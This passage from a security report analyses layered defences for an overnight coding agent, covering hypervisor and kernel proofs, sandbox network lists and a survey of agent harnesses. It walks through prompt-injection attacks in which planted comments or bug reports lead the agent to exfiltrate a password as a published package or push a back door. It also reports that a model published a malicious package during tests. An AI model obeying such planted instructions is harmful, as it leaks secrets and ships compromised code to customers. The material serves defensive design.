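The link between the hypervisor and the guest kernel holds, at least for memory. NIAP assumes that the operating system runs on a trustworthy platform, which can be virtual, and leaves that platform outside the evaluation. For cloud systems, it recommends evaluating the virtualization separately. AWS's proof supplies much of what the kernel needs:

- **A₁:** the processor and the Rust compiler are correct.
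- **G₁:** no other virtual machine can read or change this one's private memory.
- **A₂:** no other virtual machine interferes with the kernel's memory.
- **G₂:** the kernel enforces its file permissions and keeps its processes apart.

G₁ implies A₂ for the operations that the proof covers. The kernel also depends on its virtual devices behaving properly. AWS hasn't finished verifying device management, so that part remains in Q.

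A link like this also doesn't strengthen the upper layer's evidence. G₂ still depends on an EAL1 evaluation, so the pair as a whole is not proved. The proof beneath the kernel removes one way for the kernel to fail, interference from a neighbour.

#### A link that breaks

Suppose the company had built the agent on PocketFlow and kept the shell. PocketFlow's theorem assumes effect exclusivity, so A₂ is "every outside effect passes through the dispatch loop". The sandbox beneath it guarantees G₁, that programs connect only to the three listed addresses. A shell command can contact the registry directly, which satisfies G₁ but bypasses the loop. G₁ therefore doesn't imply A₂, and the theorem, though still true, guarantees little about this deployment.

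Even a perfect proof of the hypervisor can't repair the link. Under the rules in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), a formula that connects two components may refer only to actions they share. The isolation engine's theorem covers memory, registers and devices, while PocketFlow's covers tool calls and file paths. Neither theorem has terms for what the other component controls, so something between the components has to translate one set of terms into the other.

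*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) has the same dependency in a different design. Its proofs hold only if a monitor checks every relevant effect, and it suggests using kernel hooks and sandboxing to ensure this. It also warns that the monitor will faithfully enforce a policy even if the policy is badly written.

These links can break when someone changes a setting. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each assumption to its evidence and to whoever is responsible for it. If a payment provider changes its access rules, for example, the company can trace which proofs relied on the old ones. Adding an address to the overnight agent's network list should prompt the same check.

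### Four events in one night

**In a kernel exploit**, the agent installs a malicious package that uses a flaw in Linux to take over the guest kernel. The hypervisor stops the attacker from leaving the micro-VM, although Firecracker's own code has not been formally proved correct. The sandbox software runs on the compromised kernel, so the attacker can switch off the network list, copy the repository token and send it anywhere. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that no approval rule can contain a process that has already escaped its technical boundary.

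**A read of another tenant's memory.** The same attacker tries to read the memory of another customer on the server. The hypervisor stops this too, and the evidence is strongest here because the confidentiality proof that Mulligan describes covers this case. The company has to rely on AWS's hardware allocation, rather than the proof, for protection against timing attacks.

**A secret sent to the allowed registry.** This attack needs no exploit. An attacker leaves a comment in the project with instructions for the agent to put the test database's password into a small package and publish it, along with a login for the attacker's registry account. The kernel lets the agent read the password file because the tests need it. The network list allows the connection because the agent needs the registry for downloads. A framework with a shell tool would record one permitted call. The model may refuse,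 and newer models probably would more often, but only tests support that expectation. No layer reliably stops the attack. The method is plausible, since Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public registry during Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

*Containment Verification* calls this a "property-completeness gap", where a policy fails to capture what its author wanted. The company wanted to allow only package downloads, but the policy it wrote allows connections to the registry.

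**A harmful but authorised commit.** An instruction hidden in a bug report leads the agent to add a back door to the date fix and push it to the main branch. Every layer below the model allows this because the agent is editing a file it was asked to edit and using its token for the purpose the company intended. Again, no layer reliably stops it. If the company releases new code automatically, customers could be running the back door before staff arrive in the morning.

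### A smaller token, a shorter list and fewer tools

The company can change these outcomes without replacing the hypervisor or the model.

A first step could be to have a broker outside the micro-VM hold the token and accept changes to only one new branch of one repository. A rule on the code-hosting site could require a person to approve any merge. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel could then tamper with that one branch until morning, instead of stealing access to every repository.

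The harmful commit still goes through, but it stays on that branch until a human reviews it. The reviewer becomes the layer that can stop it, and has to examine one finished change instead of approving hundreds of separate actions. The reviewer could still miss a well-hidden back door. The company also has to keep automatic tests on the code-hosting site from running the unreviewed branch with real passwords, or the commit could do damage before the review.

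The company could next replace the public registry on the network list with its own mirror, which serves approved packages and accepts no uploads, so the agent can't publish the password as a package. The company should also move the filter outside the micro-VM, where a guest kernel exploit can't switch it off.

The code-hosting site leaves a similar gap, because the attacker could supply a login for an account there too. The agent should therefore reach the site only through the broker, which accepts only changes to the company's repository. The model's server needs the same scrutiny if it lets account holders store files. Even then, the agent could hide the password in its commit, but only people with access to the company's repository could read it there.

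Zhu and colleagues measured a less selective version of this restriction. In their two network tasks, isolation cut the rate of harmful effects from 57.1% to 0.8%, but the agents' pass rate on checks of their real work fell by 24.5 percentage points. Nearly all the loss came from steps that needed the network, and the results for local code barely changed. A mirror should avoid much of that loss because the agent can still get its packages, but nobody appears to have measured this.

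The shell is the hardest of the three to give up. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, allowing only listed commands reduced harmful effects by 48.1 points and completed work by just 1.5 points. The result is encouraging, but it comes from two tasks and one model. They also found that permitted commands sometimes provided another route to a forbidden effect, and a test runner could easily do the same.

A stricter design would give the agent separate tools to read files, edit files, run tests and submit the change. The tests would run in a second micro-VM with no network connection, no token and only a disposable copy of the project. Generated code could then affect nothing outside that VM except the test report. This would largely supply the effect exclusivity that the broken link lacked, because code started by the tests could no longer bypass the framework. The company would still need a proof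 for a framework with these tools, since PocketFlow's proof covers only its own four types of action. The agent would probably also finish less work, as Eisenach and colleagues' runtime did without a shell.

### How ordinary harnesses compare

Most agent software starts with much weaker protection than this deployment has. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) surveyed 70 projects, 67 of them open source, from a list fixed on 23 March 2026. AI assistants searched each project's code using a set procedure, and human researchers checked the passages the assistants found before classifying the design. The researchers then re-examined 15 of the projects and agreed with 94% of the original entries.

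Wei found that 17% of the projects had no isolation and ran their tools directly on the host. Another 45% ran tools in child processes with basic limits (process separation), 31% used containers, and 7% used WebAssembly, a format for running code with only the access it has been given. Record-keeping was even weaker: 40% had no audit trail, 35% kept basic logs, 20% kept structured records, and 5% had logs designed to reveal tampering.

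Some of these shares must be approximate, because no whole number of projects out of 70 rounds to 35% or 5%. Wei found projects through searches and references, and the survey counts a hobbyist's tool as much as a product with millions of users. It has no category for virtual machines, and it describes what a harness provides, not where people run it. A company that runs a harness with no isolation of its own inside a micro-VM can be better protected than someone who uses a container on a laptop.

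Zhu and colleagues examined 40 better-known coding agents and confirmed 205 security mechanisms, of which 109 were off until the user enabled them. Both counts include automatic approval, which is safer left off. Without it, 83 of the remaining 175 mechanisms, or 47%, were off by default. For the closed-source products, they often couldn't tell from public material whether a mechanism existed.

Some layers are therefore much further than others from the cases with strong evidence. About 62% of Wei's projects had no isolation or only process separation, several steps below a verified hypervisor, but a company can close that gap by renting a different machine. No proved framework is available for a general coding agent, because the published proofs cover much narrower tools or only parts of a runtime. An audit trail would be much easier to add. Without one, the company might find the commit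 on its branch but have no record that the password was sent out.
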